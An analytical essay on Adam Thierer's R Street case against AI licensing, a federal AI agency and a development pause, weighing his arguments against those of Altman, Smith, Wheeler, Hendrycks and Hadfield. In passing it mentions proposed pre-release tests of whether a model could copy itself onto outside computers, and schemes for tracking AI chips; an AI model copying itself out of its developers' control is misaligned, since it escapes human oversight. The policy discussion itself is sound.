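# Adam Thierer's case at the R Street Institute against AI licensing, a new AI agency and a pause in AI development

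## Thierer's default rule and his first AI studies at R Street, to April 2023

Adam Thierer is an American technology policy analyst at the R Street Institute, a center-right think tank in Washington. Since 2023 he has opposed three proposals for governing artificial intelligence in the United States: requiring developers to get a license before training or releasing advanced systems, creating a federal agency to supervise them, and pausing work on the most capable models. His objections to all three come from an idea about law and technology that he had defended for years before ChatGPT made AI an urgent subject in Congress.

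Thierer has worked on digital policy since 1991. He directed telecommunications studies at the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, ran the Progress and Freedom Foundation, and spent 12 years at the Mercatus Center, a market-oriented research center at George Mason University. He joined R Street in 2022, according to his staff page there. His best-known book, *Permissionless Innovation*, came out in 2014, according to his Cato Institute page, with a second edition in 2016. *Evasive Entrepreneurs and the Future of Governance* followed in 2020. He also served on the AI commission of the US Chamber of Commerce, the business lobby, according to his Mercatus Center page.

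R Street was founded in 2012, when the insurance staff of the Heartland Institute, another free-market think tank, left over a billboard that likened believers in global warming to the Unabomber. Its revenue in 2024 was $15.1 million. In the R Street Institute's *Impact Report 2025*, management acknowledges that no research organization is entirely free from outside influence and describes its safeguards, including fundraising standards, but names no donors. The Packard Foundation's *R Street Institute* page lists $600,000 in 2024 for work on American self-government, and the Hewlett Foundation's *R Street Institute* page lists support for cybersecurity work and general operations. The *R Street Institute* profile on Grantable, an aggregator that draws on tax filings, lists $28.3 million in grants between 2018 and 2025, including $7.1 million from Hewlett, the largest giver. These filings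 cover grants from foundations and other nonprofits but not direct gifts from technology companies, so they cannot show whether the industry helps fund R Street's work on AI.

### Two defaults

Thierer uses "policy default" to mean the rule that applies to innovators before they release a product. He favors permissionless innovation, under which people may develop and release new technology without prior approval and the law deals with harms as they appear. The alternative is the precautionary principle, which keeps a technology off the market until its developer shows that it is safe enough. In *Getting AI Innovation Culture Right*, R Street's Policy Study 281, Thierer (2023) says that permissionless innovation treats an invention as innocent until proven guilty, while the precautionary principle treats it as guilty until proven innocent.

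Suppose a start-up writes software that ranks job applicants. Under a precautionary rule, the company would have to test the program for bias, file the results with an agency and wait for approval before selling it. If the agency found the evidence too weak, the company would have to test again, while employers kept sorting applications as before. Under Thierer's rule, the company can sell the program as soon as it works, and anti-discrimination law applies from the first sale. If the program turns out to mark down applicants over fifty, they can sue under the Age Discrimination in Employment Act. If the company advertised the program as free of bias, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive business practices, can also take action. The company then repairs the program, or pays damages and loses customers.

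When the permissive rule fails, the program wrongly turns down applicants before anyone notices, and they may never learn why they weren't called. A failure of the precautionary rule hurts the people a good program would have helped, who are even harder to identify. Thierer's case relies heavily on this second group. He writes, "You will only get as much innovation as you allow," and calls this the most basic lesson of economic history.

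The courtroom analogy is weaker than it seems, because the presumption of innocence protects a person from punishment by the state, whereas a company that waits for approval is delayed. American law already requires drug companies and aircraft builders to prove their case in advance, and few people regard that as presuming guilt. The dispute is about whether it does more harm to delay a safe product or to allow a dangerous one, and the answer could well differ between a hiring program and an airliner. Thierer does allow exceptions, and his criteria for them became important once he turned to arguments about human extinction.

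### The internet as precedent

Study 281 was in part a reply to the *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*, a nonbinding document the Biden White House released in October 2022. The Blueprint recommended extensive testing before deployment, early public consultation and, in some cases, an independent ethics review. Thierer had few objections to these as good practice, but he feared that Congress, the agencies or the states would make them compulsory. He pointed to bills such as the Algorithmic Accountability Act of 2022, which would have required large companies to file impact assessments with the FTC. To show where such mandates lead, he used the history of telephone and broadcasting regulation.

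For most of the twentieth century, companies in those industries worked under operating licenses, price controls and limits on the lines of business they could enter. Regulators justified these rules as serving "the public interest", but Thierer argues that they mostly protected firms already in the market. In the 1950s DuMont, an aspiring national television network, could not satisfy the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which steered licenses toward local stations, and viewers waited another 30 years for a fourth national network, Fox. Governments also granted local telephone monopolies and in return required basic service for the whole community. Thierer says that vouchers for poorer households, which he calls "phone stamps", could have met the same goal and left room for rivals. When the economist Ronald Coase proposed at a 1959 FCC hearing that the government auction radio frequencies,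 people laughed at him. The auctions did not come until the 1990s, and Thierer reckons that the delay held back investment in new communications services for decades.

Computing had no regulator like the FCC. Thierer describes it as "born free" because Steve Jobs and Bill Gates needed no license to launch a computer or a program. He asks the reader to imagine that the FCC had governed computers in the 1950s and ruled that only vacuum-tube mainframes served the public interest. The personal computer would then probably have arrived much later.

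Three decisions in the 1990s gave the internet the same freedom. The Clinton administration opened the network to commerce, which it had previously barred. Congress passed the Telecommunications Act of 1996, which largely ignored the internet except for Section 230, the provision that shields online services from liability for what their users post. Then in July 1997 the administration published its *Framework for Global Electronic Commerce*. Its five principles asked governments to let the private sector lead, to refrain from unnecessary rules, to keep any necessary law simple and predictable, to respect the internet's decentralized character, and to treat online commerce consistently across borders. (In later testimony to Congress Thierer added another precedent from the same years, the Internet Tax Freedom Act.)

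By 2021 the digital economy accounted for $2.41 trillion of value added, or 10.3 percent of US gross domestic product, and 8 million jobs. Thierer holds that online business flourished "precisely because" the country had set up no Federal Computer Commission or National Internet Agency. In Europe, by contrast, he argues that heavy regulation drove innovators and investors across the Atlantic, and that it is now difficult to name a leading global information technology company based there. He therefore recommends keeping the same default for AI.

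### Other explanations for the American boom

A before-and-after comparison is weak support for "precisely because", and Thierer's own account of the history includes several other possible causes. Section 230 is the most awkward for his argument. He calls it the "lynchpin" of the growth of digital platforms and thinks it likely did more for economic growth than any other provision Congress had enacted in half a century. But Section 230 removes liability after launch and has nothing to do with approval before it. For AI, Thierer recommends freedom at launch, with courts making firms pay for the harm they cause. Internet platforms had that freedom but escaped much of the liability. If the immunity was the main cause of their growth, the 1990s are evidence for a more lenient regime than the one he proposes, and a poor test of whether lawsuits can do the job he gives them.

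The administration's decision to open the network to commerce fits his thesis better, since it removed a barrier, but public research money had largely built that network. Venture capital and skilled immigrants appear in the study as things that good policy attracted, though they may equally have been there before that policy. Apple and Microsoft date from the 1970s, so the United States entered the internet age with an established computer industry and investors who understood it. It also had a very large home market in one language.

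Europe offers the closest comparison, but it is less clear-cut than Thierer suggests. The European Union's E-Commerce Directive of 2000 forbade member states to require prior authorization for online services, so on permission alone Europe had something close to his default during much of the period in which American firms pulled ahead. Its other rules, such as those on data protection, were heavier and may well have hurt. Thierer cites a European Commission estimate that the quality management system required under the AI Act, then still a draft, would cost roughly $193,000 to $330,000 to set up and $71,400 a year to maintain, a burden for a start-up but negligible for Google. Yet separate national markets, many languages and scarcer venture capital could produce the same gap, and he does not try to separate these causes. China also complicates the argument, because Thierer names it as a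 major competitor in advanced technology while describing its innovators as facing serious threats from overbearing regulators.

The DuMont and spectrum cases still support a narrower claim, that a federal licensing board for computers would probably have slowed the boom. They show a plausible mechanism, in which an agency that must decide in advance which services to allow tends to hear most from the companies already providing them. But this does not show that the absence of such a board caused the boom.

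The communications rules in Thierer's history also had a different purpose from rules against dangerous products. They mainly rationed entry, set prices and spread service, so they are good evidence of the drawbacks of prior approval but weak evidence of what harm it might prevent when a product is dangerous. Thierer concedes that the internet brought unforeseen privacy and security problems, some still unsolved, but replies that regulators could not have solved them all in advance without stunting the technology. This is believable for the internet of 1996 but less persuasive for harms that developers can describe before release, such as a hiring program repeating the bias in its training data.

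### Soft law and the law behind it

A month later, Thierer (2023) made the constructive half of his case in *Flexible, Pro-Innovation Governance Strategies for Artificial Intelligence*, Policy Study 283. He is pessimistic about legislatures because technology changes faster than statutes, a mismatch that scholars call the pacing problem, and a polarized Congress makes it worse. He therefore looks to soft law, meaning standards, codes of conduct, voluntary audits and similar norms that guide behavior without binding legal force. Researchers at Arizona State University had already counted 634 such programs for AI from 2016 to 2019, more than a third of them started by governments.

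Professional standards are meant to work at the design stage. Bodies such as the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, which has more than 420,000 members, and the International Organization for Standardization write guidelines on matters like safety and transparency. A company adopts them and appoints an ethics officer or review board to catch flaws before customers do. Thierer admits that signing a list of principles is not enough. He wants professional bodies to certify ethics officers, much as the International Association of Privacy Professionals certifies privacy staff, and perhaps to award seals of approval to products. Buyers could then ask for the seal, which would give firms a commercial reason to earn it.

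Audits and impact assessments test whether the finished system meets the code. The developer or an outside auditor looks for bias, security holes or other dangers before or after launch, and the developer fixes any problems found. In red teaming, a related technique, testers deliberately provoke harmful outputs so that the developer can update the model to avoid them. Thierer wants all this to stay voluntary because he expects compulsory audits to bring delay and political meddling. The AI Risk Management Framework, which the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published in January 2023, would give auditors a common method. It is also voluntary and allows for risks that nobody has listed yet. NIST and another Commerce Department agency would also run a standing working group where companies, academics and activists could agree on new practices as problems arose.

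A firm that ignores a voluntary standard at first faces embarrassment, at most. Thierer gives two examples of its effects. Google set up an outside advisory council on AI in 2019 and dropped it almost at once after protests about some of the members. In 2022 Axon, which makes Tasers, announced plans for a Taser-equipped drone to stop school shootings, against the advice of its AI ethics board. Nine board members resigned, and Axon halted the project. Concern for its reputation did restrain Axon, but only after the board had failed to dissuade it and board members had gone public, and the product was one that made headlines by itself. A hidden defect in credit-scoring software would be unlikely to get the same attention.

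Thierer calls ordinary law a backstop for when embarrassment isn't enough. The FTC can act against unfair or deceptive practices, so a company that advertises that it follows a standard and then breaks it risks a federal case. Civil rights, lending and housing laws also cover discrimination by algorithms. Safety agencies can order companies to repair defective products or take them off the market. In February 2023, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) required a software update to more than 300,000 Teslas with the company's "full self-driving" package, and the cars received it over the air. Courts can award damages for negligence, defective design or failure to warn, which gives developers a reason to take care in advance. Insurers can also demand better practices from the firms they cover.

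These remedies leave gaps. The rule against deception constrains firms most when they make promises, so a cautious lawyer might advise a client to promise little. A lawsuit needs a victim who knows about the injury and can trace it to the software. Recalls work much better for a car, which has an owner, a maker and a dedicated regulator, than for a model whose files strangers have already downloaded. Thierer worries instead that America's litigious legal system will burden AI developers too much. He also counts OpenAI and Anthropic among the groups whose ethics work helps keep developers accountable, though both are developers themselves.

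Thierer's test case is the driverless car. In September 2016 NHTSA suggested requiring approval before sale, as with aircraft certification. It noted that such certification typically takes three to five years, and that the Boeing 787 had taken eight years and 200,000 hours of government staff time. The Department of Transportation then moved to guidance documents listing things that manufacturers "should consider", and kept its powers of investigation and recall. Thierer argues that because human drivers kill and injure people every day, delaying a safer alternative for years would lead to more deaths.

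This is a serious argument, and stronger than the one from the internet, because safety counts on both sides of it. But it depends on the new cars being safer than human drivers, and Thierer supports that with the opinion of "most experts", without crash figures from the years of soft law. He also doesn't weigh the hours spent on the Boeing against any safety gained. Unlike general-purpose chatbots, cars already had decades of binding safety rules and a regulator that could recall them. Thierer accepts that some advance restrictions on AI "may eventually become more necessary", and that major safety failures could change the policy for cars, but he doesn't say how much harm, or how many ignored standards, would be enough.

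## The case against AI licenses and a new federal agency, May 2023 to early 2024

On May 15, 2023, the R Street Institute published Thierer's *What OpenAI’s Sam Altman Should Say at the Senate AI Hearing*, the speech he would have liked OpenAI's chief executive to give. Thierer has Altman warn against a costly new bureaucracy and call for the White House to review what existing agencies can already do before Congress fills any gaps. The next day, Altman asked a subcommittee of the Senate Judiciary Committee for a new agency that would license "any effort above a certain scale of capabilities" and could take the license away.

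The official record, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.* (2024), includes a rough outline of Altman's licensing proposal. Before releasing a model, a developer would have to run set tests, such as whether it could copy itself onto outside computers, and independent experts would check the results. Altman thought the easiest way to decide who needed a license was by compute, the computing power that goes into a model. He would have preferred a threshold based on what the model can do, and offered two examples off the cuff: manipulating people's beliefs and helping to create new biological agents. Start-ups and open-source projects below the threshold would face lighter rules. When Senator Mazie Hirono doubted that anyone could license such a vast technology, Altman replied that he wanted the scheme for much more powerful systems than those of 2023.

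Senators from both parties liked the idea. Lindsey Graham, a Republican, and Peter Welch, a Democrat, each compared it with the license a company needs to build a nuclear reactor. Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University, preferred a model like the Food and Drug Administration's (FDA), in which a developer would have to show that the benefits outweigh the harms. Only Christina Montgomery of IBM resisted, telling Graham that she didn't think a new agency was necessary. She wanted rules for particular uses of AI.

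Nine days later Microsoft, OpenAI's largest backer, published a plan with a foreword by its president, Brad Smith. In *Governing AI*, Smith (2023) left applications to existing law and proposed a new agency to license the most capable models. AI that controls infrastructure such as the power grid would run only in licensed data centers equipped with an emergency brake. Before deploying a licensed model, a developer would have to tell the agency about its testing, Smith explained in a speech covered in GeekWire's *How can humanity reap AI’s rewards and minimize its risks?*

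In September the subcommittee's leaders, Democrat Richard Blumenthal and Republican Josh Hawley, set out a framework for a bill. The text from Blumenthal's office would require registration with an independent oversight body for developers of "sophisticated general-purpose" models (GPT-4 was the example) and of models for high-risk uses such as facial recognition. To get a license, a company would have to maintain programs for risk management, testing before deployment, data governance and incident reporting, and the body could audit applicants. This went further than Altman's proposal, since it covered GPT-4, which was already on sale. In testimony that month, Smith (2023) praised the senators for giving developers and deployers different duties.

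Thierer (2022) keeps a running list of his work online, which includes an essay on each plan. He announces a "Coming Battle over Computational Control" in one title and accuses the senators of escalating "the War on Computation" in the other. He had already made the underlying case in R Street Institute's *The Problem with AI Licensing & an “FDA for Algorithms”*, which he wrote with Neil Chilson, later head of AI policy at the Abundance Institute. The Federalist Society, a conservative legal organization, published it on its blog on June 5, 2023.

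### What a new agency would need to know

Chilson and Thierer begin by noting that the federal government already has 2.1 million civilian workers, 15 cabinet agencies, 50 independent commissions and more than 430 departments. The count is less impressive than it looks because it includes park rangers and nurses at veterans' hospitals, and it doesn't show how many of these people could test a language model. At the hearing, Senator Chris Coons had complained that existing regulators lacked resources and legal powers, and Montgomery agreed, even though she was defending them.

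Chilson and Thierer say Congress creates agencies because specialists know things that legislators don't. In their view, a new agency is worth having only if some necessary expertise is missing and belongs in one place. They think AI fails this test because it is a general-purpose form of computation. The risks of AI in policing have little in common with its risks in gaming, and dozens of agencies already understand the fields they oversee. Chilson and Thierer accept that AI has a common core of technical knowledge and that collecting it may have some advantage. But they argue that an agency in charge of every use of AI would have authority over the whole economy. They call it a "shadow legislator" that would replace Congress and parts of dozens of agencies.

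Suppose a company trains one general model and sells access to three customers. The first builds a program that ranks job applicants. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces the law against workplace discrimination, would ask whether the program rejects qualified people because of their race or age. The second sells hospitals a tool that reads scans, and FDA reviewers would ask how many tumors it misses. The third puts the model in a car, and NHTSA, the road-safety regulator, can study the crashes and order a recall. Because expertise in crashes doesn't carry over to tumors, a single AI agency would have to hire specialists in all these fields or overrule the agencies that already employ them. On these facts, Chilson and Thierer are right that such an agency would add little.

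Suppose somebody asks the same model to find a weakness in a water utility's software and write code to exploit it. The EEOC, the FDA and NHTSA would have no role. The FTC could act if the developer had falsely advertised the model as safe, and prosecutors could charge the attacker after the damage was done, if they found him. But the model had this ability before any customer signed up, and in 2023 no federal agency was responsible for checking for it before release. Such a check requires the expertise that Chilson and Thierer mention as a common technical core and then set aside.

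Their own remedy would probably miss the problem too. They want officials to study each application of AI, look for serious risks that neither social norms nor existing regulators address, and strengthen an agency that knows the industry concerned. But cyberattacks don't belong to a particular industry. Hirono had made much the same objection to IBM's plan, noting that one tool can write a joke or help with election fraud. Marcus cited Auto-GPT, which lets a language model use the internet and work with source code, and he wanted an outside agency to check such products for cybersecurity problems before release.

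One can accept most of the expertise argument and still want a new agency, as Microsoft did. Smith wrote that "in many areas, we don't need new laws and regulations" for applications, and he proposed that the new agency regulate only the models and the computers they run on. Congress could meet Thierer's objection to a new bureaucracy by giving that job to an existing body such as NIST. Congress would still have to grant it new powers, because NIST's framework for AI risk is voluntary.

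The gap had practical consequences in June 2026, when the Commerce Department used export-control law to make Anthropic withdraw two AI models worldwide over a cybersecurity risk, according to Nolan (2026), in *Microsoft's Brad Smith on Washington's AI policy*. It counts in Thierer's favor that an existing department found a way to act. But Microsoft's Brad Smith said the government had found only one tool it could use. Legal experts doubted that the move would have survived a court challenge, since export controls were never designed for models that people reach over the internet. Officials also published no standard for deciding which models to restrict. For someone who worries about arbitrary state power over computing, an improvised ban like this could be worse than a license with written conditions.

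### Who would control the regulator

Regulatory capture occurs when an agency serves the firms it regulates rather than the public. Chilson and Thierer argue that all agencies tend toward it, and that single-industry agencies are most at risk because they and the established firms both dislike disruption. If a license required a safety file that took ten lawyers and engineers a year to prepare, Microsoft would hardly notice the cost, but a start-up of twelve people might never launch, and volunteers working on an open-source model would be even worse off. A company that helps write the first rules has good reason to favor such a requirement.

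At the hearing, Marcus named regulatory capture as a danger, and Altman said that regulators shouldn't impose a burden that OpenAI could handle but a smaller company couldn't. Hawley said that agencies "usually get captured by the interests that they're supposed to regulate", and suggested letting injured people sue. Marcus answered that litigation can take a decade or more. By September Hawley supported both a right to sue and an oversight body with strict conflict-of-interest rules for its staff. Those rules might deter an official who hopes for a job at OpenAI, but they wouldn't help an agency that relies on OpenAI's scientists to explain test results. Blumenthal warned that a new agency without its own scientific expertise would be no match for the companies.

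Chilson and Thierer found it telling that Altman was so "chummy" with the senators. But the leading companies didn't keep asking for licenses. At another Senate hearing in May 2025, Altman and Smith both urged a hands-off approach. Lima-Strong (2025), in *Transcript*, describes this as a notable shift for some industry leaders. If OpenAI had mainly wanted protection from competitors, it should have wanted licensing more as it gained competitors. The political climate had changed by then, so the shift doesn't settle what Altman wanted in 2023, but it makes his early enthusiasm weak evidence of a plan to shut out rivals.

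The capture argument and the expertise argument are also in tension. An agency that supervised every use of AI would face hospitals, banks, carmakers and software firms with conflicting interests, and none of them could easily dominate it. A small agency that dealt only with the most capable models would not have to oversee the whole economy, but it would deal regularly with the same few companies. Chilson and Thierer raise both objections to "a new AI regulator", though they don't both fully apply to any single design.

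### Mandatory audits

Chilson and Thierer expected Congress to find a new agency too contentious in the short term and to turn to transparency rules instead, such as compulsory audits or "nutrition labels" for algorithms. They object that auditing an algorithm requires value judgments that checking the sums in a ledger does not. An auditor of a hiring program, for example, has to weigh accuracy against privacy, and no scientific method ranks those values. Companies also update AI systems every week or every day, so many audits would be out of date before anyone finished them. If each update needed a formal sign-off, opponents of AI would have several chances to block it. And where an algorithm selects or produces speech, politicians could use the power to audit to interfere with what people say.

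A week later, in *Comments of the R Street Institute*, Thierer made the same points to the Commerce Department. He also advised it to judge AI systems by their results in a particular setting, because many of them cannot be made perfectly explainable.

The objection about values is strong for fairness, since people disagree about what the word means, but much weaker for the tests Altman proposed. Whether a model can copy itself to another computer is a question of fact, although testers may fail to find the prompt that makes it do so. Frequent updates also matter less for a major new model than for an app. OpenAI spent more than six months testing GPT-4 before releasing it, which is long enough for an outside audit. Subjectivity is just as much of a problem for the voluntary audits that Thierer supports. Making an audit optional protects a company from a bad one, but it doesn't make the results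 more reliable for the public.

### A regulator without licenses

One reply to Thierer came from Tom Wheeler, who agreed with him about licenses. Wheeler chaired the FCC from 2013 to 2017 and oversaw more than three million licenses to use the airwaves. In *Licensing AI is not the answer* (Brookings, 2024), he describes a license as an act of exclusion that gives its holder "a golden ticket denied to others". In return, broadcasters were supposed to serve the public with fair and diverse programming, but over time the industry got those duties weakened or removed and kept the licenses. Wheeler's account is close to Thierer's own history of the FCC, though Wheeler still believes in regulation.

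Wheeler also doubts that licensing would work. The FCC sends out vans to track down pirate radio stations, and one it closed in his time consisted of a laptop and a cheap transmitter in a Brooklyn attic. Free, open-source models make "pirate AI" possible in the same way. They may be weaker than licensed models, but they are good enough for fraud and fake video.

Wheeler's alternative is a new federal agency with its own experts, which would bring companies and civil society together to write standards and could enforce them. The standards would cover the effects of AI and apply to every provider, large or small. He cites the precedent of Tickle Me Elmo, a talking toy that gave off a weak radio signal. The FCC didn't tell the manufacturer how to design the toy, but it required Elmo to meet its limits on interference. Wheeler calls Altman's proposal "two-thirds of the right idea" because he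 agrees with the standards and the agency.

Several of Thierer's objections don't apply to this plan. Without licenses, nobody needs permission to enter the market, and officials wouldn't need surveillance that Thierer calls "Orwellian," according to TIME's *The Debate Is Heating Up Over Who Controls Access to AI*, to catch people training models without a permit. His complaint about delay doesn't apply either, unless the standards require tests before release. But the expertise argument applies fully to Wheeler's agency, because he wants it to police the effects of AI everywhere. Radio interference is a single, measurable problem, but the harm done by a hiring program and the harm done by a bad diagnosis have no common unit, and Wheeler doesn't explain why one agency should set the limits for both.

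Regulatory capture also threatens Wheeler's plan, though less severely, because a license is a valuable asset that its holders will spend money to defend, unlike a standard that binds everyone. But large companies can afford to send people to every meeting where the standards are written. Wheeler cites the Frontier Model Forum, a body set up by the biggest AI developers, as part of the existing standards process, and says industry standards have so far left out the effects on society.

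If all agencies tend toward capture, so do the FDA, NHTSA and the other existing agencies Thierer would rely on instead. His best historical example of a captured regulator, the FCC, was an existing agency of the kind he now wants to use. In a letter to the *New York Times* (in *Articles by Adam Thierer*) opposing a digital regulator proposed by Graham and Senator Elizabeth Warren, he criticized older regimes "captured by old players", then said that plenty of federal bureaucracies already oversee the issues that worried the senators. He can fairly reply that capturing many agencies is harder than capturing one, and that a carmaker's influence over NHTSA gives it no influence over the regulation of medical software. This is a good reason to prefer separate regulators for the applications of AI, but it doesn't address a model that none of them is responsible for.

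Companies can influence voluntary standards too. Microsoft helped to develop NIST's risk framework, along with other companies, government agencies and civil society groups. If a large company bends a voluntary standard in its own favor, the damage to competitors is smaller because they can ignore it, but so can the company. Such standards also do not always stay voluntary. When President Biden issued an executive order on AI in October 2023, Thierer warned that agencies could use it to turn guidance into "a sort of back-door regulatory regime", as quoted in Reason's *Artificial Intelligence*. Wheeler welcomed the order as proof that the government could require safety testing without issuing licenses.

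## The case against a pause and the reply to existential risk, from June 2023

On March 22, 2023, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with dangers from powerful technologies, published an open letter. The signatories asked AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. They wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories didn't agree quickly. Two weeks later, Thierer and two co-authors answered with an essay, "Stop the AI Pause", which he lists on the Technology Liberation Front, a technology policy blog.

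Thierer (2023) gave his full reply in June, in *Existential Risks and Global Governance Issues Around AI and Robotics* (R Street Policy Study 291). He argues that a pause would not work, because rival states would carry on unless forced to stop, and that a serious attempt to enforce one would be dangerous in itself. Binding Russia and China would require a degree of surveillance and force that worries him more than AI does. Supporters of a pause therefore need a form of enforcement that would work without being intolerable.

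The signatories asked for less than the proposals Thierer attacks, since a handful of laboratories could stop for six months without a world government. He discusses their letter alongside a much more extreme essay in *Time* by Eliezer Yudkowsky, cofounder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Thierer misdescribes the essay when he writes that Yudkowsky suggested airstrikes on data centers, "potentially even with nuclear weapons". Yudkowsky proposed bombing a rogue data center and wrote that nuclear powers should accept some risk of a nuclear exchange, but he did not propose a nuclear strike. A year later, Weiss-Blatt, Thierer and Barkley (2024) quoted the passage correctly in *The AI Technopanic and Its Effects*.

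### Why rival states would carry on

Thierer expects no major power to restrict its own AI development while its adversaries may be advancing theirs, openly or in secret. Governments were already spending heavily on AI in 2023. American agencies had allocated $1.7 billion to AI research in the previous fiscal year, and Britain had announced £900 million for a new research facility and a supercomputer able to run large models. These figures include only published spending, and outsiders cannot check whether a covert program has stopped.

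His main historical example is the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972. The Soviet Union signed it and immediately began a massive secret program to develop biological weapons, and South Africa and Iraq also turned out to have ignored it. He also cites the 1997 treaty banning land mines, which more than 30 states refused to sign, including the United States, China, Russia, India and both Koreas. Russia, the United States, Britain, Australia and Israel had also opposed a ban on autonomous weapons. Even physical material goes missing. In early 2023, inspectors reported that 2.5 tons of uranium had disappeared from a site in Libya.

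The Soviet case shows that a state will cheat on a treaty when nobody can inspect it. Thierer notes that the convention lacks any real enforcement mechanism, so its failure is weaker evidence against a treaty that has one. Most states signed the land mine treaty, but the holdouts included the great military powers, which are the states that matter for frontier AI. A pause would need far fewer signatures than a mine ban, because very few countries can train a frontier model while almost any army can lay mines, but it could hardly work without the United States and China.

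Nuclear weapons are a harder case for Thierer. The world's stockpile fell from more than 63,000 in the 1980s to fewer than 14,000 by 2023. He accepts this as a success for international effort, but says nobody can tell how much of the decline is due to treaties and how much to the enormous cost of building a bomb. He adds that material cost would not limit the spread of algorithms.

### Consumer hardware and data centers

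That last premise no longer holds for the most advanced systems. Thierer writes that AI research "can be undertaken in a domestic setting with standard consumer hardware", citing a 2016 article in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. This was reasonable for much of the research of 2016, but the pause letter concerned only systems beyond GPT-4. In a debate transcribed in Brookings' *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), Representative Ted Lieu, a Democrat with a computer science degree, put the hardware behind ChatGPT at 25,000 very expensive Nvidia chips and said such projects are hard to hide because they use so much power. Microsoft alone plans about $170 billion of capital spending for 2026, according to Fortune's October 2026 article *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree*. Training at the frontier now has the property that Thierer thought might have helped to contain the bomb,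 though students can still do useful research on a home computer and anyone can run a small downloaded model.

Thierer used different numbers in the same Brookings debate, in September 2023, saying that China had 227 of the world's 500 most powerful supercomputers and the United States had 118. He also cited Falcon-180B, a free model from the United Arab Emirates that had just overtaken Meta's best open model. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, replied that the supercomputer count presumably covered machines built on general-purpose processors, which matter little for AI. He said frontier models run on graphics processors (GPUs), where American companies dominate and Washington has substantial influence over the supply chain. He argued that compute is practical to regulate because it strongly predicts what a model can do. He said models like Falcon were still behind the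 state of the art, and he saw them as a reason to start regulating compute soon.

Hendrycks made the stronger argument about hardware. But a joint pause would require both keeping chips from China and convincing China that American laboratories had stopped, and control over the chip supply can achieve only the first.

Thierer's hardware argument is weak against a six-month pause but much stronger against a permanent prohibition such as the one in the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act of 2026. As training methods improve, developers need less compute to reach a given level of ability, so a fixed limit on compute gradually stops working. Yudkowsky anticipated this and wanted the limit lowered over the years. But a lower limit would cover more ordinary machines, and if it fell far enough, enforcing it would mean policing computers in homes and small offices.

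### Bostrom's five control measures

For the second claim, that enforcement would be dangerous, Thierer turns to Nick Bostrom, then director of the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford. In a 2019 paper, Bostrom set out the "vulnerable world hypothesis", which holds that some future invention may be so destructive that it would ruin civilization unless governments became far better at preventing misuse. Bostrom wanted to slow dangerous technologies and speed up protective ones, not stop technology altogether, which he thought would require a near-halt to invention everywhere. Thierer chose Bostrom because Bostrom listed specific measures where others offered aspirations, and because many later proposals go back to his.

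One of Bostrom's five measures is to keep dangerous information from spreading. Thierer does not assess it separately, but he warns elsewhere that treaties on technology with both civilian and military uses could cover too much ordinary communication and knowledge.

Thierer thinks restricting access to materials and equipment may have merit for armed drones and other "killer robots", because they are physical objects that officials can track. He rejects such restrictions for general AI, because its essential ingredient is code and the computers it runs on have many innocent uses.

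Bostrom also suggests deterring wrongdoers by making them more likely to be caught, and doing more risk assessment. Thierer thinks both might help with killer robots, though he gives each barely a sentence. Risk assessment is close to the voluntary audits he already favors. Raising the odds of capture fits less well with the rest of the study, because the police would have to watch more people to do it.

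Thierer rejects outright the remaining measure, which is surveillance and enforcement strong enough to stop a destructive act before it happens. He asks who would set up such a system, pay for it and run it, and why any government would give the United Nations a live view of its laboratories. The coverage would have gaps, and rogue states would use them. Inspectors would also have to watch harmless work, because an exoskeleton that makes a soldier stronger could also let a paralyzed patient walk. Researchers who feared for their trade secrets might abandon useful projects. Worst of all, the same system would give its owners control over speech and movement.

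He calls this kind of trade risk substitution, meaning that the remedy removes one danger and creates another for the same people. A country that freezes its military AI may likewise reduce the chance of an accident but expose itself to a rival that has not frozen its own. At Brookings he said that advocates of global control were exchanging a hypothetical existential risk for a real one, totalitarian government.

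### Between a useless pause and a police state

This is convincing against the most extreme version of the idea. Weiss-Blatt and colleagues report that in a 2019 talk Bostrom described a necklace with cameras that would let the authorities monitor everyone in real time, though he admitted that such a system had "huge problems and risks". Few people would accept such monitoring on the evidence available in 2019 or since.

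But Weiss-Blatt and colleagues include AI chip tracking in the same catalog of sweeping controls, citing as their example Yonadav Shavit's 2023 paper *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* Under Shavit's scheme, specialized chips would occasionally save a snapshot of the model in their memory. The developer would keep records of each large training run, and inspectors would check whether the snapshots matched the records. Governments would also track the chips from the factory so that nobody could secretly stockpile them. Consumer devices would be exempt.

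Inspectors in such a system would visit data centers, much as nuclear inspectors visit enrichment plants, and would have no reason to read private messages. A state could still cheat by hiding chips before the tracking began or refusing entry to a military site, and a secret program might need only a fraction of the world's supply. Even so, this system could be the middle course that Thierer's dilemma leaves out, and he doesn't examine how well it would work. Calling it surveillance is accurate but does little to show whether it is justified, since inspecting banks and slaughterhouses is surveillance too.

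Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar and economist who then led the Schwartz Reisman Institute for Technology and Society, made a milder proposal at Brookings. She agreed with Thierer that existing agencies and courts could do a good deal, and that it was too early for licenses. Her main worry was that, for the first time, private companies were developing a technology that university laboratories could neither reproduce nor test. She wanted developers to register their largest models with a national agency before selling access, and to disclose the training data, size, known capabilities and safety tests. The agency could later refuse registration to models offered to dangerous users.

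Thierer had already said that he was "all right with certain types of registration". He told Hadfield that some transparency was practical, subject to trade secrets and security, but he denied that the government was short of information. He said that no technology in history had been studied more before its wide distribution than AI. This misses her point, because an official can't learn what a company's unreleased model can do from thousands of papers about AI in general.

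### Where Thierer accepts precaution, and what he would do instead

Thierer accepts precaution in some cases. He writes that advance restraints are easiest to justify when a harm is very likely, concrete, close at hand, impossible to undo, catastrophic "or directly threatening to life and limb". He says killer robots and pervasive automated policing with facial recognition come close enough to this description that they may require some precautionary regulation.

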